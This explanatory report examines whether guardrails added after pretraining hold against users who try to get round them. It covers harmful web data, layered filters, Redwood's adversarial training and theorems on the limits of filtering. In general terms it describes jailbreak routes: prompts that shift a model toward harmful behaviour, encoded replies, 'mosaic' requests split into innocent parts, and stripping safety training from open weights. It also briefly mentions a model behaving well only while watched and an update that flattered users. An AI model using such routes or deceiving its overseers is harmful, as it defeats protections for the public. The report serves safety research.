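# Whether guardrails added to AI models trained on internet text hold against users who try to get round them

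## How models learn from internet text and what is added afterwards

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which their developers build in stages. The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large collection of documents, most of them from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, computer code and conversations on web forums as typical material. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

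A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Marks and colleagues point out that it needs to know how to multiply to continue a worked multiplication. To continue a forum argument, it needs some idea of what the people arguing want, how they write and how quickly they lose their tempers. Pretraining rewards all of this equally, because it scores the model only on how well its predictions match the text.

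### What the pages contain

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of such text is harmful, using a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up collections that developers use for training. The researchers had a language model label every page, and counted a page as harmful only if it promoted harm, not if it only reported or discussed it.

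| Share of pages | Hate and violence | Misinformation and bias | Sexual | Illegal activity | Self-harm | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

These are rough figures. When Mendu and colleagues checked the labels against human experts' judgements on 491 pages, about one in eight flagged pages was a false alarm, and the labels missed about one in five harmful pages. The study also covered only English. A 2021 count put hate speech alone at 2–6% of Common Crawl pages, but it relied on keywords, which also catch news reports and history lessons about hatred.

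Cleaning removes only some of the harmful text. Both cleaned collections contain far less pornography than the raw archive, yet FineWeb has a larger share of self-harm pages. Filtering with a list of rude words catches pornography well but often misses politely worded pages on extreme dieting. Developers train on trillions of words, so even if only 2% of pages are harmful, they contain tens of billions of words, assuming they are about as long as the rest.

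### Why a base model will continue anything

A base model continues the text it is given, without treating any of it as a request that it should refuse. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), for example, the researchers gave base models a Reddit thread with no added instructions. The text included the title, the original post and the replies so far, and stopped just after the next user's name. The model then wrote what that user would post.

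A base model, trained only to predict internet text, continues a passage with whatever is likely to come next. It will probably continue a thread about sourdough with another post about sourdough, and a pile-on full of slurs with more slurs, because a gracious reply would be a worse prediction. In tests by Mendu and colleagues, base models produced harmful continuations about 76% of the time when the opening was harmful and roughly 10% of the time when it was harmless. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* (2024), Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the output of a model at this stage as "plausible internet content" and added that much of it would not be appropriate.

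### Behaviour and knowledge

Pretraining leaves a model with two kinds of unwanted material, and arguments about guardrails often run them together.

One is behaviour that the model imitates, such as abuse, slurs, sexual talk, or talking like a bigot or a bully. The harm is in the text itself. Producing it takes no expertise, and a single bad reply can be a complete failure, as when a company's chatbot insults a customer.

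The other is knowledge that the model can pass on, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer network. This text does damage only if it is accurate and somebody acts on it, and one answer may not help that person much. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assumes that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in the report that it is unsure of this and that a short exchange might sometimes be enough.

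Models can also learn dangerous knowledge from reliable sources. Science News gives the example of a model that might work out from chemistry textbooks alone how to poison someone. Removing hateful forums from the training text would not prevent this. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science before training can give lasting protection, while removing toxic text does not.

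### One forbidden request and the layers that could stop it

Suppose somebody with an ordinary account asks a chatbot for instructions for making a nerve agent. The chatbot is hosted, meaning the model runs on the developer's computers and the user reaches it over the internet. Several things could stop the request, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, describes a current version of nearly all of them.

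The oldest guardrail is safety training, which the developer finishes before release. It rewards acceptable answers and refusals and penalises unacceptable ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods used in this training: example conversations that people have selected, reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Developers also attack their own models and train them to withstand the attacks that worked. Marks and colleagues argue that all this refines one character, the helpful assistant, out of the many that a base model can play.

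*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) shows this change in a small experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict a user's report of a coin toss, where one result would lead to a harmless task and the other to a harmful one. The base model gave the two results roughly equal probability. The finished model gave substantially more probability to the result that led to the harmless task, although post-training normally scores only the assistant's words, not the user's.

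OpenAI tests this layer with the filters off. On the most severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also slightly more likely than Sol to refuse harmless biology questions. When a guardrail blocks a harmless request, it is called a false refusal, and stricter guardrails usually produce more of them.

The developer, or a business building on the model, then places standing instructions before every conversation, such as what the product is for and which subjects to avoid. The model receives these instructions as text, much as it receives the user's message, and gives them priority only because it was trained to. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra followed the higher-ranking instructions 99.99% of the time when users tried to override them.

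Filters are separate programs, usually smaller models, that check users' requests and the model's replies. A request filter can stop the nerve-agent question before the model answers it, and an answer filter can stop the reply before the user has read it. OpenAI combines both kinds of check. A fast program scans every message for biology, chemistry or hacking and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which judges the reply and blocks it if it is too dangerous. For higher-risk uses, another monitor tracks the model's internal activity as it writes and can hold back the answer while a further check runs.

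*Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson on the reason for using several layers of guardrails: "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is true only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. If safety training and a filter each miss one attack in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in ten thousand gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, one in a hundred still gets through. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters. Even so, when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded version of Astra with its own questions, the system refused 82.9% of those it should have refused (GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%) and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones.

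If the answer gets through, the company still has a record of the account. Slower programs, and sometimes people, review suspicious conversations afterwards. Anthropic says they can do a better job than the live filters because no user is waiting for a reply. Depending on the findings, OpenAI may put the account under stricter limits, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI calls these measures a coarse tool because a biologist or security tester can look much like an attacker, and it lets verified professionals apply for looser limits.

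Patches come last. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a forbidden answer, it can change the product to block it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days, but that deeper weaknesses would take weeks or months to fix. It was then paying between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden questions.

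### What a download takes away

Only safety training, and any patch that consists of more training, changes the model itself. The other guardrails are applied on the developer's computers. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer without those other guardrails.

| Layer | Where it acts | After a download |
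|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Inside the model | Comes with the copy, but the user can train it away |
| Standing instructions | Text in front of the conversation | The user writes new ones or none |
| Request and answer filters | Separate programs | The user leaves them out |
| Account monitoring | The developer's records | There is no account to watch |
| Patch | The model or its filters | Reaches only users who choose to install it |

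Casper and colleagues call outside filters "trivial" for such users to disable, and count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to remove the safeguards. They also compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says in The Star that removing safety training was very complicated a year earlier and now takes only a phone.

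### "After deployment"

Critics often say that developers try to fix their models "after deployment". They usually mean everything done after pretraining, because they argue that the model has by then already learned what it should not have. Taken literally, the phrase covers only patches, and filters that a developer adds or tightens once the public is using the product. Safety training happens earlier, and a careful company has filters running on the first day. "Guardrail" also has more than one meaning. The Star uses it for the training that teaches refusal, while the Anthropic spokesperson in the same article distinguishes "model training" from "guardrails built on top of the model". This report uses "guardrail" for anything added after pretraining, and refers to patches and filters by name when a claim is only about them.

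### Three meanings of "hold"

People who disagree about whether guardrails hold are often using different standards.

The strictest standard is that nobody ever gets through. No number of failed attacks can prove that a guardrail meets it, because a later attack might succeed. Developers do not claim to meet it. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model of this type. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. It considered whether this meant safeguards that are "100% effective", and decided that it meant "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. Its main reason was that the burden of a stricter reading would outweigh its benefits, but Anthropic chose the standard by which it then judges itself.

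A guardrail can also hold by making a workaround take more time, skill or money than most people will spend. Developers aim for this standard. OpenAI, for example, wants an attacker to need "considerable time and effort". The effort of finding a workaround should be measured separately from the effort of using one. If someone spends fifty hours finding a workaround and posts it online, the next user needs only a minute, at least until the developer patches it. The Star reports that some workarounds circulate widely, while people who find others keep them private so that companies will not block them.

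By the most modest standard, a guardrail that eventually fails is still worth having if it keeps a new ability from most people while others prepare. Researchers call this interval the adaptation buffer. The idea applies mainly to dangerous knowledge, since slurs give people nothing to prepare for, and hacking is the clearest case. OpenAI is giving selected defenders wider use of Astra's hacking skills so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a small number of organisations because it was so quick at finding such flaws. Open-weight models limit how long this delay can last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best hosted models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones, so even a perfect guardrail on a hosted model may provide only some months' delay before users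 can download a comparable model and remove its guardrails.

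## The argument that guardrails cannot make up for what the model has learned

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon found thousands of requests that made it misbehave. Several prominent critics thought the trouble went deeper than a rushed launch: in their view, safety training was the wrong kind of tool. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave one of the fullest early versions of the argument that December. Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton have each argued for parts of it. None of them numbered the steps, but together they come to this:

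1. By learning to predict internet text, a model learns to produce the unwanted parts of it.
2. Guardrails added later make this output rarer without removing the model's ability to produce it.
3. Users can search through possible requests faster than developers can find and close the gaps.
4. Therefore some users will always get through.

The conclusion follows from the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three million attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. This assumes that the chance never falls to zero and that attackers keep trying different things. Someone who keeps sending the same blocked request will probably be refused every time, and will lose the account long before reaching three million attempts.

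### Does a model have to learn the bad parts?

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, explained the first premise in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said that halfway through a document, a reader knows a lot about the writer's views and character, and a model has to take on that character to predict the next word. Since it trains on text by every kind of writer, he said, it must be able to adopt "any possible personality". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told CNN in May 2023 that a system trained on trillions of words "behaves very badly", to the point of giving advice on making chemical weapons.

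A useful model that could not produce the unwanted material even before guardrails were added would refute this premise. Mendu and colleagues' experiments with base models showed that models trained on ordinary web text can produce it. But developers choose the training text, and one reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that they could simply remove the offending content. The reader said that developers leave it in because nobody wants to review that much text, and that cleaning up the output afterwards will always let something through.

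So the premise holds for models trained on ordinary web text, but it may not hold for models that developers could build differently. Experiments with cleaner training data test whether it does.

### Do guardrails remove anything?

Russell compared safety training to saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!". When the model writes something it shouldn't, the trainer's disapproval leads to many small adjustments throughout the network, and the developer hopes the model won't do it again. Hinton also used the dog comparison, and called the shaping "fairly superficial" because somebody else can later take the same model and shape it differently.

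Hinton's point is good evidence that the original abilities survive safety training. It is weaker evidence on whether guardrails hold against an ordinary user. Reshaping a model requires access to its weights, or at least to a service that lets customers retrain it, and most people who try to get round a chatbot's rules can only send it messages.

Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, suggested in December 2022 that a network has to build complicated, general abilities to predict internet text, and then uses them for many purposes. Later training against one of those uses could remove the whole ability, or it could add a small rule against using it in that situation. The small rule is much easier to learn, so the network will probably learn it first and keep the ability intact. Yudkowsky therefore expects training an ability out of a network to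 be much harder than training it in. He said he could not know whether this was right, because nobody could see what happens inside a network in enough detail.

One reply to Yudkowsky was that people also hold back things they still know how to do. An adult who never swears in front of children still knows the words. If this kind of restraint works well enough in people, the fact that a model keeps an ability does not prove that a guardrail will fail, but it remains unclear why ChatGPT's restraint was so much less dependable. One guess in the same reply was that a model sees far more text that teaches it how to write than examples of what to hold back. If so, more and better examples might help a good deal.

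Counting refusals cannot show whether a guardrail has removed an ability, because a model would also refuse if it had only learned a rule against using it. A better test is to give researchers the model's weights and let them try to restore the behaviour with further training. If that takes about as much training as teaching a model that never had the ability, the guardrail removed something, but if a handful of examples is enough, the ability was there all along. Other researchers have tried to settle this premise, and the one about users' searches, by mathematical proof.

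Some specialists thought workarounds could be addressed without replacing the method. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the problems with training on human ratings, the main form of safety training at the time. They separated "fundamental" problems, which would need a different method, from "tractable" ones, which better versions of the same method could address. They classed vulnerability to attackers as tractable, along with the biases that models inherit from web text, but warned that these biases can persist through the training. The classification was an expert judgement, and they called the dividing line "soft". They also advised developers not to rely on any one safeguard.

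That advice exposes a gap in the argument. The second premise is about what remains inside the model, but a filter can work without changing the model. If the filter reliably blocks a reply, it doesn't matter that the model could write it. Critics therefore also need to claim that filters have weaknesses too and that attackers can find them. The experiment Alexander relied on most was a test of a filter.

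### What Redwood's 6,000 examples showed

Alexander wrote that the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research had needed to find and punish 6,000 wrong responses to halve the rate at which such responses turned up. He thought another 6,000 might halve it again, "but you might never get to zero". Later in the essay he shortened this to halving the "failure rate", which wrongly suggests that the system made half as many mistakes.

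*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's experiment. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. Redwood trained a second, smaller model as a filter to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the filter would miss, first unaided and later with software that suggested replacement words, and Redwood retrained the filter on the results. Alexander called this the same method that OpenAI used on ChatGPT, but Redwood trained only the filter and never trained the story-writing model to avoid violence.

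The figure of 6,000 is also rough. Contractors wrote about 6,400 of the added training examples, and other people who checked them found an injury in fewer than 60%. Another 12,500 were paraphrases by GPT-3.

| | Before the attacks | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
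| Injuries missed in ordinary story text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

On ordinary stories, the retraining changed almost nothing. The filter missed two injuries in 2,447 both before and after. It missed so few because it was very strict, blocking about a quarter of harmless sentences. That was workable here because the story-writer could propose another sentence, but a chatbot that turned away a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be close to useless. The retraining helped only when somebody was trying to beat the filter, and then it doubled the work needed to do so. The misses that contractors still found also tended to be milder, with injuries implied more often than described.

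Redwood did not think it had shown that filters must fail. Alexander had reported its explanations for the failures the month before, in Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* The team had retrained the filter only a few times. It had also rewarded contractors for getting low scores from the filter, which encouraged borderline cases over blatant ones. And some misses happened because the model simply wasn't smart enough. In one story, a character had to press a button before a timer ran out or a crate would crush her legs. The timer ran out, and the filter did not detect an injury. The models were small even for 2022, so the times in the table don't show how hard it is to beat a filter in 2026.

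### Who wins the race?

Alexander's guess about repeated halving is less gloomy than it sounds. If every 6,000 examples doubled an attacker's time, ten doublings would raise it from 13 minutes to about 220 hours, or five to six working weeks. The failure rate would never reach zero, but few people would spend that long trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

To double the time it takes to find one successful attack, the developer has to collect thousands of successful attacks. If each round doubles that time again, finding 6,000 examples for the tenth round would take contractors more than 300 working years. Redwood measured only one doubling, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why developers want software or the public to find failures for them.

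Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to use the public as "free labor" to find workarounds. Having millions of users helps attackers because more people look for workarounds, but it also helps the developer because each workaround posted online becomes a training example. Attackers keep the advantage mainly when they keep their workarounds secret.

A correction also affects more than the exact words that prompted it. Alexander pointed out that a model penalised for praising racism becomes less likely to praise sexism too. He and Yudkowsky seem to have expected different amounts of this spillover. The difference matters because developers may catch up if each correction covers a wide range of cases, but never will if it covers only the reported case and very similar ones.

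Corrections can also do damage. Alexander described a cycle in which punishing a model for unhelpful answers leads it to make things up, punishing it for falsehoods makes it offensive, and punishing it for offence makes it evasive. His example was ChatGPT avoiding the fact that men are taller than women on average. A falling attack success rate is therefore good news only if false refusals have not risen too.

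The premise that users outpace developers would be wrong if equally skilled attackers took longer to get round the guardrails in each new version, without the product becoming less useful, until developers were closing gaps faster than anyone found them. If skilled attackers still took about as long after several years of patches, that would support the premise.

### The case for guardrails that fail

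Developers such as OpenAI accept much of the conclusion. What remains in dispute is how much it matters that some users get through.

The most developed reply came in 2023 from two computer scientists and a philosopher, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They use "model alignment" to mean changes to the model's behaviour, such as safety training, and leave filters out of their analysis. They grant that there is evidence that methods applied after pretraining have built-in weaknesses, and that changes to pretraining might be sturdier, though the model might lose some ability. But they don't think this makes safety training a failure.

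The essay argues that safety training's main achievement is protecting people who never asked for anything bad. GPT-3 could already write a decent homework essay, but it could also complete the harmless opening "Two Muslims walked into a" with bigotry. No company could release such a model to the general public. Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days in November 2022, in part because it produced biased nonsense. ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks later and became a huge business, and the essay attributes the difference mostly to safety training. Users could still make ChatGPT say vile things, but only by trying to, and the essay calls it "silly" to blame the developer when a user tricks a chatbot into an insult.

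Redwood's results fit this distinction well. A filter can be nearly perfect on ordinary text even though a contractor can get around it in half an hour.

Narayanan and colleagues call model alignment "pointless" against determined attackers, because a government can train its own model. A fraudster or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to strip the safety training from an open-weight model, and the models already available in 2023 were good enough for scams and disinformation. They would defend the targets of attacks instead. Social networks should prepare for large numbers of fake posts, and programmers should find the holes in their software before attackers use a model to find them.

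The remaining users are people like a teenager who wants fifty abusive messages that seem to come from fifty different classmates. They use a product as it comes and have neither the time nor the skill to install and alter a model. Safety training is one of several defences against them. The company can also scan for known workarounds, restrict settings that weaken the model's refusals, and ban accounts. None of these defences is completely reliable, but they don't have to be for users like these.

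This seems right about bullying and most fraud. But "pointless" is too strong when only the best hosted models have an ability, because a criminal gang cannot easily get it elsewhere until open-weight models can do the same. Narayanan and colleagues' argument is strongest when a free alternative is good enough for the job.

They advise against relying on model alignment for catastrophic risks without "fundamental breakthroughs", and Alexander likewise thought the approach would stop working once a single failure could be a disaster. Russell went further and wanted to rebuild AI on a different foundation, with systems that start out unsure what people want and have to find out. That is meant to keep powerful systems under human control. As CNN noted, it would not keep them out of the hands of people with bad intentions, so it would do little to stop users from getting round guardrails.

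### The comparison with computer security

People already live with imperfect protection in ordinary computer security. Browsers, phones and banking systems all have undiscovered flaws, and their makers repair each one after somebody reports it. People still bank online because breaking in is more trouble than it is worth for nearly everyone who might try.

Alexander predicted that in a few months or years OpenAI's chatbots could approach the usual standard of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else uses the product as intended. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, stands for any attacker with the resources of a state.

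Narayanan and colleagues use the same comparison as a warning, pointing out that one failure in software security can do catastrophic and irreversible damage. They think a chatbot that only writes text is more like a social network, where moderators miss plenty of bad posts and each miss usually does little harm. But they do apply the security comparison to models with access to someone's email or files, because an attacker could send a malicious message that tricks the model into handing over private data. They expected the social-network comparison to fit less well as AI systems gained more autonomy.

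Neither essay dwells on another limit of the comparison with software. An engineer repairing a browser can usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them, but nobody can do that with a language model. A developer can train the model on the reported failure and then test whether similar requests still get round the guardrails, but attackers are running the same tests.

Alexander qualified his forecast by saying that correcting failures would not help once even one failure was disastrous. It would also fail with a model clever enough to behave well only while people were watching, because its developers would never see the failures they needed to correct.

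Four years later, the forecast can be checked, and one of its two parts could be right while the other is wrong. The first part is that finding a workaround becomes a job for specialists. This may have happened, and the evidence would be how long expert testers need and how much developers have to pay them. The second part, that everyone else uses the product as intended, is harder to satisfy. It is wrong if one obsessive posts a workaround and thousands of people copy it before the developer reacts, or if criminals with no special skill routinely get the help they want. Both parts can apply only to hosted products.

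## Mathematical proofs about the limits of guardrails

The critics' argument rests partly on two claims, that safety training leaves the unwanted behaviour inside the model and that some request will always bring it out. Both are general enough to try to prove mathematically, and since 2023 several groups have published theorems on one or the other. The coverage has been emphatic, as in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). The main theorems prove that something is impossible, but only for models, filters or rules with particular properties, which real products may or may not have.

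### A model as a mixture of two parts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model on its own, without filters. They take one trait at a time, such as politeness, and suppose that every sentence has a true score for it, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's probability of producing any text as a weighted average of two parts:

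P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

The model is split into a well-behaved part, P₊, and an ill-behaved part, P₋, whose average score stays below zero whatever text comes before. The two parts reflect the mix of polite and rude sources in the pretraining text. The weight α is the ill-behaved part's share before a user has typed anything, so if α is one in a billion, the model will hardly ever misbehave unprompted.

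The shares change as soon as there is some text to continue. Someone reading an unsigned article does something similar. They may start out almost sure that one columnist wrote it, and change their mind after a few sentences that sound like another. In the mixture, the odds shift by Bayes' rule:

odds of the ill-behaved part = α / (1 − α) × P₋(text) / P₊(text)

Text that is a million times more likely under the ill-behaved part than under the well-behaved part multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by a million, for example from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

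The quantity β measures how distinguishable the two parts are, and so how quickly the odds can shift. Each new sentence the ill-behaved part writes is usually more probable under that part than under the well-behaved one. β is a lower bound on the average natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. With β = 10, each such sentence typically multiplies the odds by at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

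The last quantity, ε, is a tolerance. The model counts as having failed once its average score is less than ε above the ceiling on the ill-behaved part's average score. Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, some text makes the model fail, and that this text need be no longer than

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

With β = 10, ε = 0.1 and α = 10⁻⁹, the three logarithms are 20.7, 2.3 and 1.4, and the formula gives 2.4 sentences. If α is 10⁻¹², it gives 3.1, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 0.7 of a sentence. For the formula to give 100 sentences, α would have to be about 10⁻⁴³³.

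This is worse for developers than the earlier calculation about three million attempts. In that calculation, the attacker kept sending requests and waited for a rare failure, whereas here the text itself makes failure likely.

Other safeguards increase the amount of text a user must write to get round the guardrails, but enough text still works. Having the system write a thousand replies and pick the best-behaved one adds log 1,000 to the sum, or another 0.7 of a sentence at β = 10. Standing instructions can add more, because under some further assumptions the required text grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also lower the odds of bad behaviour again, so the user has to write more in total.

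Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 13B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The finished chat model stood in for the well-behaved part, and copies retrained to be disagreeable or hostile to immigration stood in for the ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 and log 1/α at between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. The model began to show the unwanted trait after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and standing instructions delayed this by about one more sentence.

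The base version of the model had a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training lowers α, making the unwanted behaviour rarer, but raises β, making it more distinct from the model's other behaviour. Each sentence in a prompt would then do more to elicit the unwanted behaviour.

Invented numbers show how the two effects could compete. For a base model with α = 10⁻³ and β = 2, the formula gives an upper limit of 5.3 sentences on the text needed to provoke the behaviour. After training, with α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10, the limit falls to 2.4 sentences, even though the behaviour has become a million times rarer. Shorter texts may work in both cases, so the drop doesn't prove that the trained model is easier to provoke. Wolf and colleagues note that base models take little effort to provoke. Results for two traits in one old model are also weak evidence for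 a general law.

### What the mixture assumes

On paper, anyone can split any model into two weighted parts. The theorem depends on stronger assumptions: the ill-behaved part has to stay ill-behaved after any text at all, including a page of polite refusals, and it has to stay distinguishable from the well-behaved part sentence after sentence. (An appendix relaxes the second condition somewhat.)

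That description seems fair for a trait like rudeness, which can affect everything a person writes, but it fits dangerous knowledge less well. A model explaining how to make a nerve agent might write most of its sentences just as a chemistry textbook would, and scoring them one at a time wouldn't show whether the instructions work. The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence. Wolf and colleagues say they could extend it to paragraphs, with different values of α and β, but they didn't estimate either value for long technical answers.

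The theorem also requires α to be above zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that the usual kinds of safety training can't reduce α to zero, because they only reweight what the base model might write. Multiplying a positive probability by a small positive factor never makes it zero.

They also put a range of models behind filters of increasing effort, and found that the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that some harmful output will always remain, because they counted harm by looking for keywords, which can also appear in harmless replies, and their filters were simple.

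A probability of exactly zero for abusive output may be the wrong target. A model trained on no abusive text would still give every string of words some tiny probability, but it might have no coherent ill-behaved part for a prompt to bring out. Experiments are needed to show whether developers can produce such a model by removing text before training.

### Judging what a text means

A filter can work even if the model keeps all the harmful behaviour it learned. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter could be perfect, and the answer depends on the rule it has to apply. A program can check in a single pass whether a reply contains a word from a list of slurs. Rules about meaning are harder to apply, and the clearest case is computer code, which chatbots write in large quantities. One example is a rule that forbids any program that would wipe a user's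 files.

No filter can apply that rule correctly to every possible program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Someone could write a program that first runs another, harmless program and wipes the files only if that one stops. A perfect filter would have to forbid the combined program if the harmless one stops and permit it otherwise. To do so, it would have to determine whether the harmless program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can always do.

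Mathematicians call such problems undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to every rule about what programs compute, except rules that allow every program or none.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a more exact result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. For a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and produce a perfect filter, which is impossible for an undecidable rule.

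A developer can learn almost nothing about how often a filter makes mistakes from the fact that it makes infinitely many. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and, in ordinary use, wrongly blocks permitted texts at less than that rate. It passes the permitted texts on a huge but finite list of likely texts and blocks everything else. For an undecidable rule, no single method can produce all such filters.

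Attackers, however, write requests designed to get past the filter. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of those succeed, the filter lets forbidden text through at least once every 20,000 requests on average, no matter how rarely it errs on other requests.

A chatbot's replies also have a maximum length, so the number of possible replies is finite, and a table of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Nobody could write out that table because it would take too much time and storage, but that is a different obstacle from undecidability.

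Amer and colleagues add that a monitor can control a program's actions without predicting them from its code. A monitor that receives every command before it runs can block the one that would wipe the files. This could help with AI agents, which run commands on a computer for their users, but not when the harm comes from text that somebody reads.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broader claim that no finite set of guardrails is robust. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. In announcing the proof, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Apostol Vassilev works, wrote that some prompt will get past the rules of any AI system, and that "it's just a matter of finding it."

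The proof shows that a checker cannot prove certain true statements about a forbidden prompt, namely that no short program can print it. This does not mean that a filter must let the prompt through, because a filter can block a prompt without proving such statements. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt would block it.

Glukhov and colleagues proved a second theorem, for replies of limited length. A forbidden text is still forbidden in code if its reader can decode it, but a filter that checks only replies cannot detect which codes a user can read. Any innocent reply stands for a forbidden one in some code, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

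In practice, the model has to get the code, usually from the user, and apply it without error. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result does not hold for a filter that checks the request and the reply together.

### Harmless pieces that add up

Glukhov and colleagues point out that people can also get round a filter that judges every reply correctly, by combining permitted answers into something forbidden. Malicious software, for example, can consist of parts that each have an ordinary use. If someone asks for these parts in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time would allow each reply. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests "mosaic prompts".

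In the extreme case, two permitted replies are enough to convey any text, because one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The proof is valid, but such an attack is far from practical. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight binary digits each, would take 24,000 separate replies, and every request would also have to get past the request filter. A company that reviews user accounts would have plenty of time to notice.

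Asking for the answer in larger pieces takes far fewer requests, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Anyone can get the letters of the alphabet from a chatbot, but when the pieces are that small, knowing how to assemble them amounts to knowing the answer already.

So this weakness helps experts more than beginners. It could still matter for software, because a model can sometimes supply the plan as well as the parts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Account records at least give a company a chance to connect requests that look innocent on their own.

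### When the model has more computing power than its filter

A finite filter could be perfect in principle, so the main obstacle is the computing power it needs. A hosted filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects, or it would add a great deal to the price and delay of every reply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can make the filter fail.

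Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve, and extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the original version, the solver squares a number r, divides by a large number n, keeps the remainder, and repeats this t times:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

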